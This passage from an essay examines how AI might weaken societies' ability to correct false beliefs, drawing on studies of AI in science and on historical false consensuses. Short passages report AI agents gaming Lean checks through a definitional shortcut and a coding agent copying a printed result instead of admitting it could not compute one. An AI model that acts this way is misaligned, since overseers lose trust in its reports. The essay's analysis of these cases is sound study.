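Some of the damage could come much sooner. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven ways AI could make institutions fail. Two concern people's beliefs, and one is the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The other four are floods of submissions, fakes that are easier to make than to check, decisions that nobody can audit, and reliance on a few suppliers.

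Public offices can be flooded with submissions even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections to answer them. Until now, the effort of writing a request or an appeal has usually kept the numbers manageable, but AI removes most of that effort.

The submissions need not be false, so making AI more truthful would not solve this. An agency could use AI to sort them, but a filter strict enough to stop the flood would also reject submissions from real citizens. Fees and complicated forms would mostly keep out people with little money or time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer channels that are harder to flood, such as panels of randomly chosen citizens or websites where people vote on short statements instead of writing their own.

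Checking fakes can also take more work than making them. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November instead of voting in the primary. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states. The investigation succeeded, and Biden won the primary easily.

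For courts, the main problem is finding out how an AI system reached a decision. A judge can put an official under oath and demand the file. An AI system can also give reasons, but they may not be the real cause of its decision. The company that made it may refuse to reveal how it works because that is a trade secret. The system may also make millions of decisions, far more than any court could review.

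From 2016, the Australian government used a simple automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people on welfare. The scheme assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year, so those with irregular work seemed to have been overpaid. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one of these debts was unlawful, and it later cancelled or refunded hundreds of thousands of others. Critics could win because the error was simple enough to explain in a sentence. A language model that gave each person a different, plausible reason for their debt would have been harder to challenge.

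But outsiders could test such a model much as they could test an AI tutor, for example by giving it the same case a thousand times with only the applicant's name changed. This requires a court or regulator that can force the company to allow the tests.

A country that relies on a few foreign suppliers for its chips and AI models can lose access to them, as American export controls on chips have shown. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a government that uses a foreign model imports its developer's rules about what the model will discuss and which views it treats as reasonable. The government can avoid some of this by adapting and running a model whose weights are public.

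A bigger worry for error correction is that an agency, the court that reviews it and the reporter who investigates it might all consult the same model. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that they were right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that together they were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, the usual formula is that n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44, and with that correlation a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.3.

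### What AI has done to science so far

Researchers have been able to measure some of AI's effects on science because scientists keep better records of their work than any government does. At least up to 2025, the results do not support the most alarming predictions.

One fear is that AI narrows what scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to map the papers so that those on similar subjects were close together, then measured how large a region a sample of papers covered. The region was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't, and papers that used AI prompted 22% less follow-on engagement among scientists. However, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who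 didn't. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI needs data, so researchers use it on subjects where there is already a lot.

However, only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so a slightly narrower focus in those papers could hardly have narrowed science as a whole. Most of the papers that used AI relied on older kinds, such as programs that classify images, rather than language models.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in the variety of research topics after chatbots arrived in late 2022. They compared the terminology of randomly chosen pairs of papers, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the variety stayed the same. In computer science, it had already been falling since 2015. In health and life sciences, it fell faster after 2022, as predicted, but most of the drop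 disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about such things as licences and authors' contributions. Journals had standardised their formats, which made the papers look more alike.

Scientists who use language models seem to read more widely. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) that scientists were 12% more likely to cite books after they began writing with AI. They also cited slightly newer work that was no more famous. None of these measures shows whether the scientists' own work is right.

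There is better evidence that AI increases the amount of unreliable work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they started using AI, depending on the website. They could not show that AI was the cause, since people may take it up when they already have a lot to write. They also found that polished writing had become a misleading sign of quality, which means editors can no longer rely on it as a quick test of a paper. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to get into a journal, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely.

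Some of the new papers follow a formula. NHANES, an American health survey, publishes data on hundreds of variables, and anyone can search the data for a variable associated with a disease. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found an average of 4 such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals.

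Such searches can produce findings by chance alone. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05), so someone who tests a hundred unrelated variables can expect about five false discoveries. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a single variable to depression and applied a standard correction for multiple tests. The correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires the k-th to have a p-value below 0.05k/(28 × 3.93), where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28. Only 13 of the 28 links passed. One that failed, between muscle mass and depression, had p = 0.008, which would be significant by itself, but it tied for 14th place, where the limit is under 0.007.

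The other 15 links aren't necessarily false, and nobody has shown that AI wrote these papers. Suchak and colleagues suspect paper mills, companies that sell ready-made manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Paper mills existed before chatbots. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, they may have produced more than 400,000 papers in twenty years, and the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspect papers after buying another company.

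References to papers that don't exist are easier to trace to AI, because language models often invent them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of the works cited in 111 million references. A small share could never be found, mostly because of formatting errors and obscure sources, but that share began to rise in 2023. From the increase, they estimated that there would be 146,932 invented references in 2025 across papers in four large collections. Most were in papers that had only a few of them and otherwise looked normal. When a preprint (a paper posted before review) contained an invented reference, the published version still included it 85% of the time.

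The true number of invented references is quite uncertain. A study in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found at least one in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. Its count for 2025 implies a rate about one-fortieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for journal papers in August of that year. The *Lancet* study counted individual fabrications, whereas Zhao and colleagues attributed the whole increase in untraceable references to AI. A third group had to withdraw its finding that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were bad. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) traces most of that figure to faults in the group's method and puts fabricated references at about 0.14%.

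The problem is growing by all of these counts. Invented references rarely make a paper's conclusion false, and matter more as a sign of how little checking goes on. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, so if authors, reviewers and editors all fail to, they are unlikely to have checked the statistics.

### AI as an error-finder

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials in which human reviewers caught only between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. AI systems now seem to do better.

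For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. Together the systems caught 93, because they missed different errors. This fits the finding about the nine judges. A vote fails when most of the judges share a mistake, but in a search, only one system needs to find each error. However, pooling the systems' reports also pools their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

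All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. Without that statement, a careful human reviewer would ask whether they had published only the results they liked.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers about AI and found an average of 4.7 apparent mistakes in each. They then examined 316 of these, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, or 83%. That left almost one false alarm per paper. Most of the real mistakes were minor, but one paper, for example, overstated the size of its dataset a hundredfold. The checker caught 60% of planted errors, so it probably missed many real ones too.

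AI can also redo a study's calculations. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two AI systems the data and code from 54 studies. The better one, Anthropic's Claude Code, got the right answer on 93% of 221 tasks. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that AI can often reproduce results using only a paper's text and data, and that its failures can reveal poorly explained methods.

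Ten of the tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues set were impossible because some of the data or code was missing. Claude Code always recognised this when it had only the files. When it could also read the published paper, it was right in only 19 of 30 attempts (63%), because it tended to copy the printed number instead of reporting that it could not calculate one.

So an AI system can stop being an independent check once it has seen the accepted answer. In this test, researchers can easily prevent that by withholding the paper. That would not work for a false consensus, which would appear many thousands of times in a model's training data.

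Finding a mistake is only the first step in correcting it. Liebig's meat extract, for example, kept selling even though his critics had good measurements. Journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand, far fewer than are likely to be seriously wrong. Editors who have little time to deal with ten complaints will have even less time for each one if an AI system sends them ten thousand.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

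Mathematicians were using computers to check proofs long before chatbots existed. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians proved it with a computer's help in 1976, and by 2005 a program had checked every step. The same kind of check for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, took more than a decade and ended in 2014. AI has made this work much faster, and according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, two mathematical results from 2026 took only hours to days to put into a form that a computer could check.

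Programs such as Lean make this possible. Lean takes a proof written as computer code and tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. The code that does the checking is small enough for people to inspect. Its result does not depend on who wrote the proof, so a mathematician as famous and stubborn as Liebig could not get a bad step accepted. Even if a government banned a theorem, anyone with a laptop could still verify the proof.

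Even here, someone has to check that the computer has proved the right thing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives several examples of proofs that passed without establishing what they were supposed to. In one project, AI agents got 34 of 71 tasks accepted by exploiting a shortcut in a definition. In another case, a theorem held only because the class of objects it described contained nothing except zero. Lean can't detect these failures because it has no access to what the author meant. But reading a theorem's statement takes much less time than reading its proof, so people can still check the statements.

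In the experimental sciences, a program can check the arithmetic but not whether the researchers measured honestly or designed the experiment well. Checking that requires new measurements, like those Fick and Wislicenus made when they climbed the Faulhorn. AI can suggest which experiments to repeat and, with robots, carry out some of them. Repeating an experiment is slower and costs more than checking a proof in Lean, but it is still an independent check.

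Historians can't rerun the past, so they compare documents, ruins and witnesses' memories. Whoever controls an archive can remove the evidence that would prove them wrong. The systems that Litvak tested were worst at noticing that something was missing, which is a serious weakness for historical work. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that AI agents may one day act as archivists, reorganising records and so affecting what later generations can find. A government that controlled those agents could make a document hard to find without destroying it. Copies held abroad would offer some protection.

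The effects of a policy often become visible only years later, and there is no second country in which the government did something else to compare them with. Economists still disagree about the effects of decisions taken decades ago. Governments could make their mistakes easier to find by trying a policy in some places first, as China did when it introduced its textbooks province by province, though not to help researchers. AI could then analyse the results quickly, but it couldn't make this comparison if every place had adopted the policy at once.

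Moral questions are harder still, because people disagree about what would show that a moral view was mistaken. No measurement settles how much the interests of animals count, or what one generation owes the next. AI can help by testing the factual claims in a moral argument. Defenders of slavery, for example, made many false claims about enslaved people. But someone who accepts the corrected facts may still hold the same moral view, and no tool checks moral views the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

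## Private doubt, communities and the end of past false consensuses

Soviet plant breeders praised Lysenko in public and went on breeding wheat by the methods he condemned. Anyone who judged by speeches and textbooks would have thought they agreed with him. When a false consensus rests on people hiding their real views like this, which is called preference falsification, it can last for decades and then collapse within weeks, as public support for several East European governments did in 1989. Such collapses are reassuring only if whatever made the doubters speak up would still work in a society with advanced AI.

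### Why almost nobody sees it coming

In September 1977, a CIA study concluded that Iran was an island of stability and that the Shah's position was very secure. Sixteen months later the Shah fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

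In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) compared these misjudgements with similar ones in France in 1789 and Russia in 1917. He argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so nobody, including them, knows how many of them there are.

In Kuran's model, everyone has to side publicly with either the government or the opposition. One person's choice hardly affects who wins, so people choose by what it will cost them personally. Belonging to a large camp brings friends and rewards, but lying about one's views is unpleasant. Let x be a person's private opinion, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people they expect to side with the opposition. They will openly oppose the government if

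F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward of belonging to the opposition's camp, f is the reward of belonging to the government's camp, and N is the comfort of being honest. In the simplest case, each term equals the number in its brackets, and the condition becomes S ≥ 1 − x. Someone entirely against the government (x = 1) will speak out alone, while someone with x = 0.6 waits until 40% of people have spoken out.

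The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had called this tipping point a "threshold", meaning the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks out even if no one else does. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are dissenting.

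If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still speaks out, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two dissenters. In Kuran's terms, one person's private opinion has moved from 0.9 to 0.8, and the average from 0.55 to 0.54. The two groups would look almost the same in a secret ballot, but in public everyone in the first group opposes the government, while 90% of the second group supports it.

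A much angrier group can still do nothing. If all ten people had a threshold of 1, each would act once one other person had, but nobody would go first.

Large populations are less finely balanced, because many people share each threshold. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, so the theory can easily explain any outcome afterwards, and Kuran's examples can't remove this weakness. We can attribute a regime's fall to many hidden opponents, and its survival to a gap in the thresholds or to real support. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, complains that popular talk of "Twitter revolutions" leaves out important parts of Granovetter's model. The theory gives us good reason to distrust public unanimity, but no reason to expect any particular case of it to break soon.

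### Churches, unions and families

The stuck group of ten can get unstuck if the two people with thresholds of 2 promise each other to speak out together. Each can then count the other as well as the lone dissenter. That makes three dissenters, which is enough for the person with threshold 3, and soon all ten have joined. But the two have to trust each other, and they need somewhere safe to talk.

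In East Germany, people could often share their private doubts in a church. The Protestant churches were the only large organisations that the Communist Party did not run. In May 1989, activists, many of them from church groups, watched officials count the votes in local elections. They found far more votes against the official candidates than the government reported when it announced nearly 99% support.

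St Nicholas Church in Leipzig had held prayers for peace every Monday for years. In September 1989, people began to march through the city afterwards. A few thousand came on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October, and at least 200,000 two weeks later. Nobody had to announce a time and place, and each week's crowd gave people a better idea of how many would come to the next. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, although East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, had said in January that it would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years.

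In Poland, the trade union Solidarity had nearly ten million members when the government imposed martial law in December 1981. The government banned the union, but Catholic parishes went on hosting lectures and helping the families of prisoners, and underground printers kept publishing. In June 1989, the government allowed a partly free election, and Solidarity won all 161 seats it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and this election finally let Poles express theirs.

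These people were mostly hiding a dislike of their government. The official account of the Katyn massacre is closer to a false consensus about a fact. In the spring of 1940, the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers. The Soviet Union blamed the Germans, and after the war Poland's communist government enforced that story through its censors and schoolbooks. But many families had stopped getting letters from the prisoners in the spring of 1940, more than a year before German troops reached the area. When activists put up a memorial in a Warsaw cemetery in 1981 with the date 1940 on it, the police took it away. The Soviet government admitted the truth in April 1990.

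The lie had lasted fifty years, so many of the victims' children were still alive. After a hundred years, it might have been harder to overturn. Private doubts protect a society only if people pass them on. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a teaching page on Kuran's later book, explains that private opinion eventually moves against ideas that people cannot express, because someone who has never heard an idea may never think of it.

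Communities can also pass on prejudice. In their working paper on German antisemitism, Voigtländer and Voth found that immigrants' children who grew up in Germany tended to be about as hostile to foreigners as the Germans in their town, but the immigrants themselves showed no such pattern. Local traditions could also protect people from prejudice. In towns where left-wing parties had been strongest, people who grew up under the Nazis were not detectably more antisemitic, on a broad measure, than other Germans. A country with many kinds of community is therefore more likely to have one that happens to preserve the truth.

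The protests of 1989 turned out so differently from earlier attempts mostly because Soviet policy had changed, not because of communities. East Germans rose against their government in 1953, Hungarians in 1956, and Czechs and Slovaks tried to reform theirs in 1968. Soviet troops ended all three attempts. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops, so protesting became less dangerous and everyone's threshold for joining in fell. The churches and unions helped people use that opportunity.

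### What AI could do to the thresholds

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. The Stasi had to recruit each informer, who could then report only what he or she heard. An AI system could read every message and listen to every call. If that made punishment certain enough to raise all ten people's thresholds by one, nobody would have a threshold of 0, so nobody would speak.

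The police might not need to frighten everybody. If they arrest the person with threshold 0 in advance, the other nine stay silent, whereas if they arrest the person with threshold 5, five people still dissent. An AI system that could infer private opinions from people's messages could pick out the potential first dissenters. The ruler could also use it to find out how unpopular he was, which the Shah did not know. But people who know that the system is reading their messages will hide their opinions from it too. And for now the police are people who might themselves dissent if enough others did.

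AI can also create fake people. Suppose the original ten respond to the share of voices against the government rather than the number, and the second person needs to see 10%. If the government adds one fake loyalist, the lone dissenter is one voice in eleven, or about 9%, and nobody follows. Adding a fake dissenter to the stuck group would have the opposite effect, because it would bring the number of dissenters to two, which is enough for the next people to join. Exiles or a foreign government could try this, and so could secret police who wanted to see who would respond.

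Once people learn that many online voices are fake, they will probably discount all of them. Dissent would then count for little unless it was hard to fake, like the crowds that marched in Leipzig in 1989. That would favour governments, because marching takes much more courage than posting a comment.

AI might lower thresholds in other ways. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes two experiments, published as *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, in which 14,779 British adults had conversations with AI that averaged about seven minutes. The researchers measured what people then did, including whether they signed real petitions. But signing a petition in Britain is safe, so such experiments are weak evidence of what people would do if they risked losing their jobs.

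A trustworthy count of private opinions would probably help more, because people could learn how many others agreed with them before anyone took a risk. AI would make it cheap to interview millions of people and summarise their views. But people under a dictatorship would have to believe the interviews were anonymous.

AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or comfort, could matter because the promise between the two people in the stuck group depended on friendship. Estimates of how many people use AI this way vary with the question. Vallance's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* reports research by the government's AI Security Institute, which found that a third of British adults use AI for emotional support or social interaction and one in 25 do so every day. In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), four in five people aged 18 to 24 had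 tried an AI companion, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit".

Children use chatbots more for schoolwork than for company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children, and their parents, for *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Of the children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Ofcom released a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on the same day. According to Children of the Digital Age's summary, one concern in the paper is that a chatbot may do harm through the way a long relationship develops, even if no single message is objectionable.

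Tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, give some support to that concern. Its researchers held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in thirty replies from mainstream systems was high-risk. Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants. Harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on, mostly because the chatbots went along with conspiracy theories. No real children took part, and the conversations had at most ten prompts, so the tests cannot show what happens over months.

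An AI companion that tends to agree with its user might encourage true doubts as well as false ones. Someone in 1970s Poland who suspected the truth about Katyn could have discussed it with a chatbot without risking a friend's safety, provided that the chatbot's owner didn't pass the conversation to the police. But a chatbot can't join a protest, and each friend's promise in the example worked because it added a dissenter whom other people could see. If people confide their doubts only to a companion, they may feel better but remain just as isolated from one another.

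None of these surveys covered whether people with AI companions see less of their friends or are less willing to dissent. Only one adult in 25 uses AI for support or conversation every day, so it is unlikely to have replaced many friendships yet. AI companions would become a serious obstacle to error correction if they replaced groups like the Leipzig congregation and one company or government controlled what most companions said.

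### Germany after defeat

Losing a war does not necessarily correct the beliefs that led to it. After Germany lost the First World War, many right-wing politicians blamed the defeat on Jews, pacifists and socialists. In 1945 the Allies occupied the whole country and tried to change what its people believed. They ran or licensed all the newspapers, revised the school curriculum, imprisoned hundreds of thousands of people involved with the regime, and made millions fill in questionnaires about their past. In the American zone, the authorities forced many Germans to attend films about the concentration camps, but people could still refuse to look at the screen.

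Beliefs changed much more slowly than the newspapers did. In surveys collected by Voigtländer and Voth, the American military government estimated in 1946 that almost 40% of Germans were antisemites. The figure was about a third in surveys from the early 1950s, and later studies found similar proportions into the 1970s. Because open antisemitism had become taboo, some Germans who professed tolerance were presumably falsifying their preferences again, this time in favour of the better view. This may still have helped, because children heard less of the old propaganda. As noted earlier, far fewer of those born after the war became committed antisemites.

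The four occupying powers approached re-education differently. The Americans investigated so many people that their programme affected a quarter of the population in their zone. They often punished minor offenders quickly and left the most important cases until last, when many serious Nazis could escape punishment. Support for the programme among Germans in the American zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949. The British concentrated on removing powerful Nazis and caused less resentment.

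Half a century later, 6.7% of people in the former American zone were committed anti-Semites, compared with 3.9% in the British zone, 3.0% in the Soviet zone and 7.6% in the French zone. Differences in how these regions voted before the war explain little of this, since adjusting for them only reduces the gap between the American and British zones from 2.8 percentage points to 2.5. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that re-education worked better where people thought it was fair.

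That is plausible but hard to prove with so few zones. The regions differed in other ways, the sample includes few French-zone towns, and the Soviet zone later had forty years of communist government. The best support is that even within 100 kilometres of the boundary between the American and British zones, people in towns on the British side were less antisemitic.

### East Germans after reunification

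Germany's division is a second test of how long beliefs outlast the government that taught them. East and West Germans were much alike before 1945, then lived under opposite economic systems until 1990. *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared their views after reunification. East Germans, especially older ones, favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, but the difference was gradually shrinking. The paper estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

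About a third of the gap arose because the East was poorer and its people therefore gained more from redistribution, not because of what they had learned under communism, according to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of an earlier version of the research. But East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how people's lives turn out.

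The summary gives the time to convergence as 20 or 40 years and cites the fall in the main left-wing party's share of the eastern vote between 1998 and 2002 as a sign of progress. That was a poor sign, because the party won about a quarter of the eastern vote in 2005. Twenty-seven years after reunification, East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans, and the two groups were converging more slowly than before. Even some people born after 1990 seem to have inherited this preference from their parents.

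How much a government should redistribute is largely a question of values, so East Germans would not be correcting an error if their views became more like those of West Germans. But the evidence suggests that a worldview takes decades to fade after schools and newspapers stop promoting it, and that some of it may last longer.

### Other endings

Comparison with other countries can change the minds of people in power too. In September 1989, Boris Yeltsin, the future president of Russia, visited an ordinary supermarket near Houston. He later described his despair at how much it offered compared with Soviet shops.

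Economic failure can force a government to change course without admitting its mistake. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported impossibly large harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved. The food shortage showed that the reports were false, but not who was to blame for the famine. China's leaders had abandoned the policy by 1962, yet for years the government went on blaming the famine largely on natural disasters.

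A leader's death often makes criticism possible. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the Communist Party's congress. But a successor may share the dead leader's mistakes, as Khrushchev did in supporting Lysenko. Kuran adds that revolutionaries who take power often repress their own former supporters, because they remember how quickly the last government's support collapsed. This repression can create a new false consensus.

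### North Korea

North Korea's government has survived most of these events. The North started the Korean War by invading the South in June 1950, and Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that Kim Il-sung had planned the attack with Stalin's approval. The government still teaches that the United States and South Korea started the war. That false account has lasted more than seventy-five years, through the deaths of two leaders, a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the deaths of almost everyone who was an adult in 1950.

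Each of these events could have ended the false consensus but did not. Both leaders who died left power to a son. The famine gave people a reason to doubt the government's competence, but no evidence about who had fired first in 1950. The young learned the official history at school. The state also took over the groups where people might have shared doubts. Every household belongs to a neighbourhood unit whose head reports on the residents. The authorities may also punish a dissenter's whole family, so dissenters endanger the people they would most naturally confide in.

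Comparison with other countries has had some effect in North Korea. People smuggle in South Korean dramas on memory sticks, and the government takes the dramas seriously enough to have made distributing them a capital crime. About 34,000 North Koreans have reached the South, and many report that they had come to doubt what they were taught. They are not a representative sample, since most are women and most come from provinces near the Chinese border. Nobody outside the country knows how many North Koreans sincerely believe the official history.

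North Korea is evidence that a government can keep a false account of the past in place for at least three generations without advanced AI, using informers, prison camps and radios fixed to state stations. It is not evidence that a government can do so permanently. East Germany's government also looked secure in 1988, after almost forty years in power, and it fell the next year.

### Only counting the recoveries

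The list of false consensuses that ended makes recovery look almost inevitable, partly because historians can identify a false consensus only after someone has discovered the error, so the list leaves out any that still persist. Similarly, someone who estimated life expectancy from the gravestones of people born in 1990 would conclude that nobody lives to forty, because the sample leaves out everyone still alive.

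Suppose a hundred false consensuses have formed in the past three centuries and thirty have ended. A historian's list would contain those thirty and perhaps a few ongoing ones, like North Korea's, that foreigners can recognize. The list would look much the same if the rest had never formed, so we cannot learn from the historical record what fraction of false consensuses end.

The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because many groups drop a false belief within a few weeks and leave no record of it. The famous examples therefore probably lasted longer than most, which makes the typical false consensus look more durable than it is. But we can learn little from this bias about the most durable cases, which are the ones that matter for whether a false consensus could be permanent.

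The examples are not independent of one another either. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within months of each other, after the same change of policy in Moscow, so they should count as one lucky event rather than six separate recoveries.

Outsiders also helped end most of these false consensuses. The Allies occupied Germany, East Germans had a richer West Germany next door, and geneticists abroad continued the work that Stalin had stopped. Exiles in London could publish what they knew about Katyn while people in Warsaw could not. If AI spread the same false belief everywhere, no foreign army, neighbour or exile would have the correct account. The closest precedents are errors shared across whole civilisations, such as the belief that bleeding cures most diseases. Doctors eventually corrected that error themselves, but it took about two thousand years.

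### Which ways out would remain

AI would affect each of the past causes differently. The table gives a rough judgement of these effects under a government that controls the AI systems its people use, and in a country where people can choose between competing systems.

| What ended the false consensus | One government controls the AI | People can use competing AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Military defeat | Open, unless that government dominates the world | Open |
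| Foreign comparison | Narrower | Wider |
| Economic failure | Narrower for beliefs that affect production; little help with history | Wider, because people can trace a failure to its cause |
| A leader's death | Open for now | Open, though voters seldom need it |
| New cohorts | Much narrower | Open, unless the systems share the error |
| Internal dissent | Much narrower | Probably wider |

Even without AI, nuclear weapons have already made military defeat much less likely for the states that have them. North Korea first tested one in 2006, and no country is likely to occupy it as the Allies occupied Germany. Leaders still die, though some writers on lock-in expect rulers to find a way to avoid death.

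Economic failure is more complicated. AI might make a badly run country rich enough that its people never face the kind of shortages that discredited communism. Its rulers would still suffer the consequences of mistaken beliefs about crops, but not of mistaken beliefs about the past.

AI's effects on dissent and on new generations are the most worrying, because they need the least new technology. A government could already use AI to read people's messages and teach their children. In a free country, the same tools help a critic search archives, translate foreign evidence and find people who agree.

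A ruler who wants to make a false consensus permanent has to close nearly all of these routes. As an invented example, suppose each of the six has a 10% chance of ending the consensus in each generation, independently of the others. The chance that the consensus lasts ten generations is then 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If AI closed three of the routes, the chance would rise to 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it closed five, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In reality the routes are not independent, since a lost war often ruins the economy and kills the leader too, and AI that closed one route might help close the next.

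## What would count as evidence

Nobody has measured any of the percentages in that example, and a society that had already lost several of its ways of correcting mistakes might not notice. Suppose two countries each discover 20 serious mistakes in a year, in schoolbooks, medical guidelines and official statistics. The first country made 25 mistakes and caught 80% of them, while the second made 1,000 and caught 2%. Someone following the news in either country would hear of roughly the same number of corrections.

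Agreement and calm don't show whether a society can still correct its mistakes, since a true consensus can be as quiet as an enforced one. Counts of retracted papers are also ambiguous. If a country's journals retract fewer papers than they used to, its scientists may have become more careful, or its editors may have stopped looking for errors. A sudden rise may mean that the editors have started checking papers more carefully.

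### Estimating the errors nobody has found

One way around this problem is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch, as Litvak did with AI reviewers. But this method only covers the kinds of errors that the person planting them could think of.

Another way to estimate how many errors remain unnoticed is to have two teams search the same material separately. Suppose one team finds 40 errors in a country's history textbooks and the other finds 50, with 20 errors on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so its 50 errors are probably about half of the total, which would be about 100. The teams have found 70 different errors between them, so about 30 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way.

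The method works only if the teams are independent. If both relied on the same AI model, the second team might find all 40 of the first team's errors and ten more. The estimated total would then be 50 (40 × 50 / 40), and the teams would conclude that they had found every error, even if a shared blind spot had caused both to miss others.

### A theory that nothing could refute

It is easy to describe the danger from AI in a way that makes every observation seem to confirm it. Agreement can be read as a sign that AI has made people think alike, quarrels as a sign that it has split them into camps, and a lack of complaints as a sign of how thorough the control is. Popper thought that a theory was not scientific if no observation could refute it.

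Yang and colleagues warn that opinion could become both more uniform and more fragmented. They could be right about both, but then a fall or rise in the variety of opinion tests the theory only if its supporters say in advance which they expect, where and by when.

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. How much it matters depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Take the hypothesis that AI will stop some society from correcting a serious mistake for several generations, and suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives it a 10% chance. A study then produces a worrying result that had a 60% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The new probability is

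(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%.

The table adds the opposite result of the same study, and both results of a more decisive one.

| Result | Chance of it if the hypothesis is true | Chance of it if the hypothesis is false | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak study, worrying | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Weak study, reassuring | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7% |
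| Strong study, worrying | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Strong study, reassuring | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3% |

For each study, the average of the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each result is, is exactly 10%. So a study that could raise someone's worry must also be able to lower it, and anyone who would be more worried after either result has made a mistake.

Many weak results can add up. Five independent results like the one in the first row would raise the probability to about 46%. But five surveys that share a flaw provide closer to one survey's worth of evidence, and most of the weak results on this subject share flaws, such as short follow-up.

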